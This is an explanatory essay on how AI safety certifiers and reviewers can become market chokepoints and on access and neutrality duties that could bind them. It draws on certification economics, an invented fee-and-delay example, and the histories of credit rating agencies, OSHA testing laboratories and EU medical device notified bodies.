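# AI safety gatekeepers as chokepoints, and the access duties that could bind them

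## What a safety gatekeeper is and who needs access to what

A safety gatekeeper is a body that decides, on safety grounds, whether to give an approval that a product or its user needs by law or in practice. Drug regulators are gatekeepers, and so are the laboratories whose safety marks appear on kettles. AI gatekeepers are newer. Some are public offices that examine a model before its developer releases it. Others are private, and a few are the developers themselves.

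When an AI model can't be sold or used without approval, it matters who can refuse approval, to whom, and on what terms. A start-up can't sell its finished model without approval, and a bank that can't get a model its rivals have is at a disadvantage it can do little about. The gatekeeper may be right to refuse either of them, but it could also refuse for a bad reason, keep them waiting, or ask for something in return. A gatekeeper that nobody can bypass controls a chokepoint, a point others must pass and where the gatekeeper can refuse, delay or charge them.

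Lawmakers and courts have often imposed an access duty on companies that control chokepoints, such as railways and telephone networks. An access duty requires the holder of the chokepoint to deal with those who ask, on stated terms. It may come with a neutrality duty, which requires the holder to treat similar applicants alike and not favour its own business or allies. Neither duty requires the holder to approve applicants, just as a driving examiner who has to test everyone who books does not have to pass them.

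### From a test report to a ban on sales

People use the words testing, certification, accreditation and licensing loosely, but the differences matter here because someone can hold power over a product at any of these four levels.

Testing means determining a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory puts a voltage across the pot's wiring and records how much current leaks. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a test does not include an attestation, which is a declaration that the pot meets a requirement. An attestation by the manufacturer is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, while one by a body independent of both maker and user is called certification, and that body is a certifier. In accreditation, a third party attests that the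 certifier is competent and independent. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies vouch for their own compliance, although they sometimes assess one another.

Everything in this chain depends on the standard. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard covering the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. A shopper who sees only the mark cannot tell which of these parts the certifier checked.

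Nothing described so far stops anyone from selling an uncertified pot. A licensing rule would, because it makes an activity unlawful without permission. Ontario has something close to one for electrical goods. Under the Government of Ontario's *Product Safety* (2007), a regulation made under the province's Electricity Act, no one may use, advertise or sell an electrical product without approval. One way to get approval is through a certifier's report and mark, and the certifier must have both national accreditation and recognition from the province's Electrical Safety Authority. Whether a shop may sell the pot can therefore depend on a private laboratory's opinion about leakage current.

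The Electrical Safety Authority can suspend or revoke a single product's approval on listed grounds, such as undue hazard. It can also stop recognising a certifier by written notice, and the regulation lists no grounds for doing so. This second power reaches well beyond a single product. In its public list, *Recognized Approval Marks*, the Authority warns that if a field evaluation agency (a body that inspects individual items or samples) labels goods with a mark after the mark has been withdrawn, those goods count as unapproved and no one may sell them in the province.

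### Why anyone needs a gatekeeper

Buyers cannot see for themselves whether a product is safe, such as whether a pot is well insulated, and the problem is worse with AI. In *AI Gatekeepers*, a study of what financial law can teach about certifying AI, Langenbucher (2026) notes that companies that build or use AI know far more about their systems than their customers do, and that the models' opacity adds further uncertainty. A developer's own claim to be careful does not settle the matter, because a careless developer would make the same claim. An independent certificate gives a careful developer a way to prove it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on trust in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

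Even if buyers were better informed, someone would still have to require the safety check, because much of the harm falls on third parties. An unsafe coffee pot mostly endangers its buyer, who therefore has some reason to pay for a safe one. A model that can break into computer networks endangers people who never bought it, and some buyers may want it for that ability. Sellers cannot be relied on to arrange the check either. Langenbucher remarks that even in a competitive market, a firm may find it cheaper to sell a poor product and budget for the lawsuits than to hire a costly gatekeeper.

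The remaining question is why the check should come before release and from outside. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration appropriate where a failure would have small consequences, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to remove bad products from the market. Some AI models fit these conditions poorly. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) stress in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that nobody can retract a model once its developer has made it publicly downloadable. The case for an outside check before release is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off, though perhaps not before someone has done damage with it.

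### What keeps a gatekeeper honest

The classical theory of gatekeepers comes from financial markets, and its model gatekeeper is the auditor. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented. An auditor can withhold cooperation by refusing to sign a company's accounts, but this gives the auditor leverage only if the company needs the signature.

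An auditor would use that leverage against a paying client mainly to protect its reputation, according to Langenbucher's summary of Kraakman and of John Coffee, another American legal scholar. An auditor has many clients, and its signature is worth paying for only because investors trust it. As a rough model, let *g* be what the auditor gains by helping one client cheat, *R* the value of the business it would lose if the cheating came out, and *p* the chance that it does come out. An auditor moved only by self-interest stays honest when *pR* is greater than *g*.

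Most known failures happen because one of these quantities is too large or too small. Critics cited by Langenbucher observe that markets often cannot tell afterwards whether a gatekeeper failed, which makes *p* small. A single client may pay enough, especially in consulting fees, to make *g* large. A firm close to shutting down or a partner close to retiring has little future business to lose. The calculation may also differ between the firm and an individual partner, whose career can depend on one client.

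AI certifiers have some of these weaknesses from the start. Specialist start-ups have little reputation to lose, and Langenbucher thinks it may be rational for them to win clients with overly positive certificates. Established audit firms have a reputation to protect, but they may sell consulting services to the companies they audit. It is also hard to show that a certificate was wrong, because terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" are far less settled than an accountant's "going concern". Langenbucher concludes that accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods suit AI gatekeepers better than strict liability, which would make them pay for harm regardless of fault.

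The classical worry, however, is mostly about gatekeepers who are too lenient. Reputation does much less to deter wrongful refusals. Passing a dangerous model may lead to an accident and an inquiry, but the public sees nothing when a certifier rejects a safe one, and the developer's complaint sounds like any rejected applicant's. A gatekeeper that cares about its reputation might even refuse whenever it is in doubt. Competition can offset this only where a rejected applicant can take its fees to another gatekeeper.

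### Four kinds of AI gatekeeper

Langenbucher sorts AI gatekeepers into established auditors and lawyers, specialist start-ups, and bodies with public accreditation. Many in the first two groups are advisers whose clients can ignore them. They become gatekeepers in the sense used here only if investors or insurers start requiring their approval. A list based on who can refuse would differ from Langenbucher's.

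**Government reviewers** examine models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It invites developers to give federal agencies a 30-day look at models with advanced cyber capabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*), but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

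**Licensed private verifiers** would certify AI developers under a government licence. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield have proposed such a scheme. As Langenbucher describes it, the government would require companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, draws on the same idea.

**Notified bodies** are certifiers that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems. Langenbucher finds that the Act requires a notified body mainly for certain biometric systems, and only where harmonised technical standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. Member states were still designating these bodies in May 2026.

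**Developers that restrict their own models** run restricted-access programmes that give selected users a model, or a less guarded version of it, that others cannot have. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find highly complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These developers sell the models they restrict and may compete with the people they turn away.

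### Access to what?

Arguments about these bodies often turn on "access", and the word covers at least four different requests.

A developer may want access to review, which means being able to get its model examined at all, and on the same timetable as its rivals. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August 2026 and, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not released it publicly in September. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had read the rules, but open-source developers mostly had not. Even if the reviewers are fair, a developer that has read the rules will find it easier to pass.

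A user, such as a hospital or a security researcher, may ask for access to a restricted model, and the model's developer usually decides. Under the executive order, though, Alston & Bird note that developers are to work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get early access. Officials who review a model would then also have a say in who uses it first, which is one reason people confuse the two requests. A model can pass review and still be unavailable to most people who want to use it.

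New certifiers want access to the certification market. Ontario's list of recognised marks includes more than two dozen certifiers, so a manufacturer that dislikes one can generally try another, but a new certifier's mark is worthless in the province until the certifier is accredited and recognised. The Electrical Safety Authority controls that recognition and also runs its own field evaluation service, which appears on the same list as the firms it recognises. Perhaps nobody has ever abused this arrangement, but a neutrality duty is meant to address this kind of conflict of interest.

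Finally, an evaluator needs access to the model it tests. Here the gatekeeper requests access, and the developer can refuse. Kembery and colleagues distinguish which part of the model is shared, such as its outputs or its weights (the numbers that training produces), from what the recipient may do with it, such as sample answers or fine-tune the model (train it further). An evaluator with only a chat window can collect bad answers but cannot directly test how the model would behave after fine-tuning. NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not include every frontier developer.

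The safety risk of granting access differs across the four cases. Reviewing one more developer's model takes staff time but endangers hardly anyone. Giving one more user a model that can attack networks may be dangerous in itself. Admitting a weak certifier could lead to lenient certificates later. Wider access for evaluators creates more places from which secrets can leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. The danger of opening a harmful model to everyone therefore doesn't justify turning developers away from review.

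### Market power and political power

Whoever controls one of these forms of access may gain market power or political power. Market power is power over price, entry and rivals. A certifier has it if it can double its fees without losing clients, or delay a newcomer's product while approving an established firm's. Political power is leverage over conduct unrelated to safety. An official uses it by hinting to a company that approval would come sooner if it dropped a lawsuit, even if the official makes no money from it.

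Ontario has more than two dozen certifiers, so no single one is likely to have much power over price, but the Authority can still withdraw recognition from any of them. Adding certifiers may therefore greatly reduce market power while leaving political power with whoever decides which certifiers are recognized.

Vague rules also increase political power, and the executive order does not itself define the "covered frontier models" to which it applies. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the missing criteria, together with the government's role in choosing trusted partners, give the executive "a great deal of discretion" that it could use against companies. His argument concerns what the order permits and does not show that anyone has misused it, although in the same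 month the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

Private gatekeepers can hold this kind of power too. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators make large firms police their business partners. The firms must write a right of inspection into their contracts, and must pressure or punish partners who break the rules. Van Loo thinks this method is promising for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that it will create "unaccountable authority" if poorly designed. A developer that decides who may use a restricted model can likewise write conditions into its contracts, and users with no comparable model may have to accept even those unrelated to safety.

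## How a safety certificate becomes a chokepoint

A developer that can sell its model without a certificate will buy one only if the certificate brings in more than it costs, so the certifier has to keep its fees low and its service quick. This changes when others, such as courts, insurers or hospitals, begin to rely on the certificate.

### Someone starts to rely on it

A safety certificate becomes a chokepoint most directly when a law requires it. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to have an independent audit every year. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed by the US Department of Commerce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists eight such laws and bills in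 the United States.

Connecticut took a milder route in May 2026. Its pilot verification scheme is voluntary, but according to BABL AI, an AI audit firm, a verified developer may use the result as evidence when sued for personal injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that welcomed the law, calls this "a meaningful market incentive". The incentive could strengthen once most of a developer's competitors hold the certificate, because going to trial without one may then look reckless.

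Insurers and large buyers can produce the same effect without a statute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call on governments to require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. They also expect clearer insurance rules to give businesses a financial reason to prefer audited models. Langenbucher expects this kind of market pressure to be the rule and legally required audits the exception.

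Managers have a personal reason to prefer a well-known certificate. Barnett observes in *Intermediaries Revisited*, a study of certification markets, that such a certificate protects the people who relied on it if things go wrong. A hospital manager who bought an uncertified model that harmed a patient would have to defend the choice. A certificate from a well-known certifier would make that defense easier than one from a better but unknown certifier.

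By this stage the certificate is worth as much to the developer as the profit from the sales that depend on it. A developer that expects $6 million in profit from a model, and cannot sell it uncertified, will pay a fee of $2 million and would also pay $4 million. Raising the fee barely reduces the developer's demand for certification until the fee equals the expected profit, and then the developer drops out.

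### Why certifiers stay few

A certifier can exploit this only if developers have few alternatives. Barnett finds that mature certification markets usually have four or fewer dominant providers, many of them decades old. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must serve its first clients at or below cost while it builds one. Those clients must also learn a new procedure and take a chance on an unfamiliar certifier. The Enron scandal of 2001 destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, but roughly a decade later, when Barnett wrote, no new firm had joined the handful that audit large American companies.

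Barnett finds many certifiers in mature markets where an umbrella body vouches for all of them. Accreditation and recognition play a similar role in Ontario, so its many electrical certifiers are less of an exception than they appear.

AI adds its own shortages, starting with qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the frontier developers. Independence rules would shrink it further by barring people from evaluating a developer if they or their close family hold shares in it. Politics may remove others. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement active in AI safety.

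Evaluations also have high fixed costs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access to the developer's systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets that access, so a developer could keep a new certifier out of the market by denying it access. Lawsuits are another deterrent. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less capital than developers, may decline to examine the riskiest systems.

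Sometimes the law itself limits the number of verifiers. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) allowed the state's consumer protection department to approve at most five for the pilot.

Adding more certifiers would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Barnett reports that crowded, immature markets attract complaints about confusion and lax standards. Competition can also reduce the future profit that gives a certifier a reason to stay honest. But a protected position lets an established certifier lower its standards until its users would rather risk switching.

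### What a monopoly certifier charges and reveals

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) examines how much a monopoly certifier would choose to tell buyers. In a class of markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the surplus, the total gain to buyers and sellers from trading.

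Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, show how this can happen with a certificate that involves no test. In their numerical example, a seller earns 1 if buyers know its product is good, 0 if they know it is bad, and 1/4 if they know nothing about it. Suppose the certifier charges 1/4 for a certificate and every seller except the very worst buys one. Buyers will then assume that a product without a certificate is bad. A certified seller looks average and earns 1/4, which only covers the price of the certificate. It would also be left with nothing if it didn't buy one, so it has no reason to stop. The certifier therefore takes the whole surplus, even though buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate.

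The result depends on what buyers believe about uncertified products. If buyers didn't see a missing certificate as a bad sign, sellers could refuse to pay the certifier and keep their 1/4. A certifier in a voluntary market therefore needs buyers to be suspicious. If the law bans uncertified sales, the certifier doesn't need this suspicion, because uncertified sellers earn nothing, whatever buyers believe.

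Real certifiers do test products, and in richer models they have some reason to. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, producers choose how good to make their products, and the monopoly certifier gives buyers noisy signals of quality. Celik and Strausz's main result is that a monopolist gets sellers to reveal everything they privately know through the package each one chooses, but supplies too little new evidence from testing. Better tests for weak products would tempt sellers of strong products to choose the same cheap package, and the certifier would have to leave those sellers more profit to prevent this. This is worrying for AI because developers may not know what a new model can do until somebody tests it.

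Certifiers commonly report only a pass or fail. *Coarse Grades* reports that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing firm, typically keep exact test results confidential. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's complaints that certifiers are lax in crowded markets. Perhaps competition improves certificates only where buyers can tell an accurate certificate from a flattering one.

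### An invented example: fees, waits and queues

Delay can cost a developer more than the fee does. Let *F* be the fee, *m* the profit a model earns each month, *T* the months it waits for approval and *H* the months from completion until newer models make it unsaleable. The developer could have earned *mH* but loses *F* to the certifier and *mT* to the wait, so it loses a share of its profit equal to *F*/(*mH*) + *T*/*H*.

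In this invented example, a small firm and a large firm each pay $2 million for a certificate, and each has a model with a commercial life of 12 months. The small firm's model would earn $0.5 million a month and the large firm's $50 million.

| Case | Lost to the fee | Lost to the wait | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, three-month wait | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| Large firm, three-month wait | 0.3% | 25% | 25% |
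| Large firm, one-month wait | 0.3% | 8% | 9% |

When the two firms wait equally long, the fixed fee accounts for the whole gap between them. It takes a third of the small firm's profit but very little of the large firm's. Charging in proportion to sales would close the gap, though someone would then have to cover the cost of testing small firms' models.

Both firms lose the same share to the wait, but moving up the queue by two months is worth $100 million to the large firm, fifty times the fee, and $1 million to the small one. If the certifier sells places in the queue, or gives them to its most valuable clients, the large firm will get them. One argument for allowing this is that delaying a widely used model deprives more people of it. But everyone the large firm overtakes has to wait longer, and its profit is a poor measure of what the public gains from having its model two months sooner.

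A shorter commercial life increases the share of profit lost, because both terms are divided by *H*. If the models lasted six months instead of twelve, the small firm would lose 117% of its profit and would never launch. A three-month test matters much less for a kettle that will sell for ten years.

The formula assumes steady monthly profit, but the first months may matter most. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds high first-mover advantages among developers of large general-purpose models. The formula also leaves out the salaries a small firm pays while it waits with nothing to sell, the staff time spent preparing the application, and the chance of refusal. It counts only one certificate per model, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A second $2 million fee in the year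 would raise the small firm's loss to 92%. The formula also leaves out benefits, namely the customers a certificate may attract and the accidents it may prevent.

### Raising rivals' costs

Certification can also benefit an established developer if it burdens the developer's rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the leading firm can raise its price or market share immediately, even if nobody leaves the market. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that backs it.

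Salop and Scheffman also worked out when the tactic pays. Part of any rise in rivals' costs turns into a higher market price. Call that part *k*. The leading firm profits if *k* times the rise in its rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is greater than the rise in its own average cost. In their model,

*k* = 1 / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*)*r*)),

where *s* is the leading firm's market share, *d* measures how strongly buyers cut their purchases when the price rises, and *r* measures how strongly rivals' output responds to price. If *d* and *r* are both 1 and the leading firm has half the market, *k* is one third, so the rule must raise its rivals' costs by more than three times its own. If buyers can't do without the product, *k* is close to 1 and a much smaller difference is enough. With a 90% market share, however, *k* falls to one eleventh, because rivals supply too little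 for their costs to affect the price much. A firm that dominant would have more to gain from stopping rivals before they grow.

A certification fee is a fixed cost, so it gives a rival that stays in the market no reason to raise its price, but it may determine whether a rival enters at all. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak examine this case and identify a range of fixed costs that are profitable to impose on rivals.

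The incentive is even stronger when the gatekeeper sells a competing product. Suppose the large firm in the example decides whether the small firm may enter, and the small firm's model would take $0.3 million a month from the large firm's sales for nine months. If the large firm refuses, it loses the $2 million fee but keeps $2.7 million in sales. An independent certifier that refused would lose the fee and save only the cost of the test.

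One objection is that even a gatekeeper that competes with the small firm would earn more by admitting it and charging a higher fee. After a three-month wait the small firm could still earn $4.5 million, so it would pay $4 million to get in, which is more than the $2.7 million the gatekeeper would save by refusing. Salop and Scheffman accept that a monopolist does not need to squeeze its rivals in certain limiting cases, but they think few industries fit those cases. The objection also fails if a regulator caps the fee at $2 million, because refusing is then more profitable again. A price cap without a neutrality duty may therefore lead a gatekeeper to exclude rivals it would otherwise have overcharged.

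### Do AI safety rules entrench incumbents?

Critics often predict that AI safety rules will protect the companies already on top. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warns that even voluntary federal review could become a bottleneck "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". Stout's argument depends on how much danger each new model adds. If models get better at finding software vulnerabilities gradually, as Stout believes, delaying each release adds little safety and mainly harms competition. The argument would be weaker if a new model were suddenly much better at this.

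Incumbents' support for regulation is weak evidence for the critics' claim, though it is sometimes taken as proof. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports one such endorsement, OpenAI's backing of the FRONTIER Act. In the invented example, a three-month wait costs the large firm $150 million, far more than it could ever have lost to the small firm. A purely self-interested incumbent would want the rule if it expected a short wait for itself, or if the rule also held back rivals of its own size. It might also want the rule to gain protection from lawsuits or to make competitors safer.

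Supporters of safety rules reply that size thresholds spare small firms. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to large developers, which answers much of the objection to those two measures. But a statutory threshold does not bind insurers or hospitals, which may ask every supplier for the certificate that the law requires only of the largest. Thresholds also do little for a company that is growing into a serious challenger. Vipra and Korinek argue that the cost of training the most capable models pushes that market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Any company that challenges the leaders in that market will probably be over the threshold too, although a $2 million fee would be small compared with its other expenses. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among developers of less capable models, and a fixed fee could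 do the most damage there if buyers began to demand certificates from everyone.

Certificates can also help newcomers without a well-known name because, as Barnett explains, the certifier in effect lends them its reputation. Suppose the small firm in the invented example could have sold its model uncertified. The certificate would then pay for itself if it raised monthly profit from $0.5 million to about $0.9 million, which is a large increase but a plausible one if certification lets the firm sell to hospitals and banks. The benefit is smaller when the certificate shows only a pass, because an excellent newcomer then gets the same mark as an incumbent that barely met the standard.

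The simplest reply is that a safety rule is supposed to exclude some products. If a small developer's model helps strangers break into computer networks, keeping it off the market is a success, even if that hurts the developer. Even a selfish push for stricter rules can have useful results. Puller (2006) studied firms that innovate to influence a regulatory standard, partly to raise their rivals' costs, and asked whether that innovation can leave society better off.

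### Telling justified from unjustified exclusion

Salop and Scheffman describe an exclusionary strategy as one that profits the leading firm, injures competitors, and leaves consumers worse off. A sound safety rule may meet the first two conditions, because removing a dangerous rival injures that rival and benefits an incumbent with a safe model. The remaining question is whether the public, including third parties as well as buyers, is worse off. Salop and Scheffman add that when a measure also increases demand, one must balance that gain against the higher costs and prices. A certificate that gives buyers well-founded confidence is such a measure.

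Exclusion is justified when it prevents enough harm to outweigh the lost competition and a less restrictive measure would not prevent as much. Nobody can calculate this precisely for a new model, but some evidence is fairly concrete. A refusal is suspect if an incumbent's model passed with the same test results, a fee if it far exceeds the cost of the test, and a wait if similar models got through sooner. None of these signs is conclusive, since two models with equal scores may differ in ways the test missed.

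In the invented example, the certifier tested the large firm's model within a month. Unless its own model was harder to test, the small firm spent two of its three months in the queue. That wait cost it $1 million, a sixth of its potential profit, without making anyone safer. The small firm could show this only if it knew how long the large firm had waited.

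## What happened when regulators relied on a few certifiers

Certification of frontier AI is too new to show how far certifiers use the power described above, but older markets offer some evidence. American regulators spent decades relying on a few private firms to rate bonds and test workplace equipment, and later opened both markets to newcomers. The European Union instead tightened its rules for medical device certifiers until many dropped out.

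### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators have used these ratings much like safety certificates. In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its own rules in 1975. According to Carrier Management (2013), it accepted grades only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

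The SEC called such an agency a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) but did not define the phrase. An agency that wanted this status had to ask SEC staff for a letter saying they would not object if brokers relied on its ratings. The staff had no formal criteria and no deadline. They looked mainly at whether investors across the country already used the applicant's ratings, but investors had little reason to use ratings that regulators ignored. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, counts only four more recognitions in the following 25 years, and mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid, says it first applied in 1998, and it got its registration in December 2007.

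By then Congress had replaced the letters with a registration procedure, in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Egan-Jones Ratings Company* (2026) describes the procedure. Within 90 days of a complete application, the SEC must either register the agency or open proceedings to decide whether to refuse. If it opens proceedings, it must tell the applicant which grounds for refusal it is considering, give it a hearing, and finish within 120 days of the application. It can extend that deadline by up to 90 days if it publishes a good reason, so an applicant waits seven months at most unless it agrees to wait longer. The SEC must register an agency that meets the Act's requirements unless the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity, or has done something that would justify suspending it.

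Egan-Jones has since tested this procedure as well. In 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for ratings of government securities and of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans). The firm applied to regain both in October 2025, but the SEC's deadline ran only from January 2026, when it received information missing from the original application. In March the SEC opened proceedings, questioning when the firm had begun issuing such ratings, whether its investors' certifications were valid, and whether it had adequate resources. According to Egan-Jones, the SEC declined to register it on 12 August, the last day allowed. Whether or not the refusal was right, the firm got an answer within seven months of supplying the missing information and knew the possible grounds in advance.

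The new procedure is still partly circular, because a newcomer must find users before it can get the status that would attract them. For each class of ratings, an applicant needs certifications from at least two large institutional investors who have used its ratings for the past three years.

The number of recognised agencies rose from three in 2000 to ten at the end of 2024. Of the ten agencies in the SEC's *Current NRSROs*, only two, HR Ratings of Mexico and Demotech, registered after February 2008. Nobody applied for a first registration in 2024.

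Concentration fell much less than these numbers might suggest. SEC (2025) reports that the big three held 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and about 94% at the end of 2023. At that pace, their share would take almost fifty more years to fall to 80%. But their position varies a good deal by type of rating.

| Type of rating | Big three's share, end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 99% |
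| Financial institutions | 89% |
| Corporate issuers | 86% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67% |
| Insurance companies | 59% |
| All ratings | 94% |

Government securities make up more than three quarters of all ratings. The big three hold about 79% of the rest, which is still a highly concentrated market under the 2023 US merger guidelines. The usual index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, is about 2,300, and the threshold for "highly concentrated" is 1,800.

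Newer agencies did best with specialised products. DBRS, for example, rated 94% of student loan securities by value in the first half of 2024. In some of these niches, one dominant agency has replaced another. A.M. Best, which specialises in insurers, has more insurance ratings outstanding than any of the big three.

No public list shows what agencies actually charge, but revenue gives a rough indication. The big three employed 81% of the analysts and earned 92% of the revenue in 2023, so they earned more than two and a half times as much per analyst as the other seven. High prices may explain some of this gap, as may economies of scale or fees for monitoring a huge stock of old ratings.

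The SEC's staff attribute the limited effect of open registration to private contracts. Pension funds and other investors often have guidelines that require ratings from particular agencies, and historically many named the big three. Some bond indices also accept only certain agencies' ratings, and funds that track an index have to buy what is in it. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a newer agency, testified to Congress that many companies will not buy bonds that an index excludes. Congress could stop the SEC from favouring three firms by custom, but thousands of investors had copied the same preference into their own documents.

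The effect of the 2006 Act is hard to isolate because the financial crisis damaged the big agencies' reputations soon afterwards, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. All three events should have helped newcomers, yet the big three's share fell only slightly. The same three groups had about 92% of the market in Britain, which regulates the agencies under different legislation, according to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the British financial regulator. Legal recognition may have helped the three groups become dominant, but reputation and investors' habits seem able to sustain their position.

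### Workplace equipment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar choice in the 1970s. It accepted electrical equipment certified by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" (NRTL). In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath* quotes the rule as continuing "such as, but not limited to" and then naming Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. This wording let any comparable laboratory qualify, but OSHA had not defined the term, so MET, a laboratory in Baltimore, had to prove that it was an organisation "such as" UL. Other OSHA rules required or implied that only UL and Factory Mutual could certify a product, and rival laboratories complained that they lost business as a result.

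OSHA issued a procedure for recognising other laboratories in 1973 but, as its *Safety Testing* (1988) acknowledges, never put it into effect, so the right to apply was of no use to them.

OSHA's *NRTL Program History and Background* records that in 1983, after a private laboratory sued, a court ordered the agency to remove the names of UL and Factory Mutual. OSHA did so five years later, in a 1988 rule that deleted them from 23 provisions, defined what a recognised laboratory was, and set up a recognition procedure open to any laboratory. The incumbents could keep working while their rivals applied. Federal Register (1995) explains that OSHA gave both of them temporary recognition, and that UL's lasted five years, after which it had to apply for renewal.

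MET applied within months. OSHA's *Current List of NRTLs*, as archived in 2012, includes MET, the Canadian Standards Association, Intertek and others. OSHA now recognises about twenty laboratories.

There is fairly good evidence that the 1988 rule caused much of the increase from two recognized laboratories to about twenty. Laboratories had no working route to recognition before then, and they used the new one soon after it opened. The evidence that manufacturers benefited is much weaker, because laboratories negotiate their fees privately and the list of recognized laboratories does not show how much business each one has. Larger groups have also bought some of the entrants. Entela gave up its separate recognition in 2008, after OSHA noted its purchase by Intertek's parent company, and Eurofins, an international testing group, later bought MET.

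A manufacturer can switch laboratories more easily than a company can switch rating agencies. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular published test standards, and a mark from any laboratory recognised for the relevant standard satisfies the same legal rule. KBRA and Moody's use different methods, so their ratings are different opinions. Newcomers should therefore find it easier to win business where certifiers apply a common test, although some retailers and inspectors may still prefer the UL mark because they know it.

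### Medical devices

Most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body before anyone can sell them in the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Two years later, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a recalled one and found a notified body willing to approve it.

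The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation was largely a response to such failures. It required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body reapply for designation, with experts from the European Commission and other member states helping to check each body's competence. About 80 notified bodies had certified devices under the old rules in the early 2010s. Only about 20 were designated under the new rules when those took effect in May 2021.

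A long queue followed. Notified bodies reported to the Commission that, by October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the regulation and received 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were still valid, and most were due to expire by May 2024. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The AI model in the previous section's invented example would have become unsaleable before such a process ended.

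In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. This avoided a sudden shortage but compromised safety, because devices stayed on the market under certificates from the system that the EU had decided was too lax. When certifiers lack the capacity to carry out a stricter check, the public may go without it for years.

Low-volume products were especially at risk of withdrawal. Children's heart specialists warned that they could lose catheters sold in very small numbers, because a new certificate cost more than the product earned. These devices had often been in use for years, and withdrawing them would have made some patients less safe.

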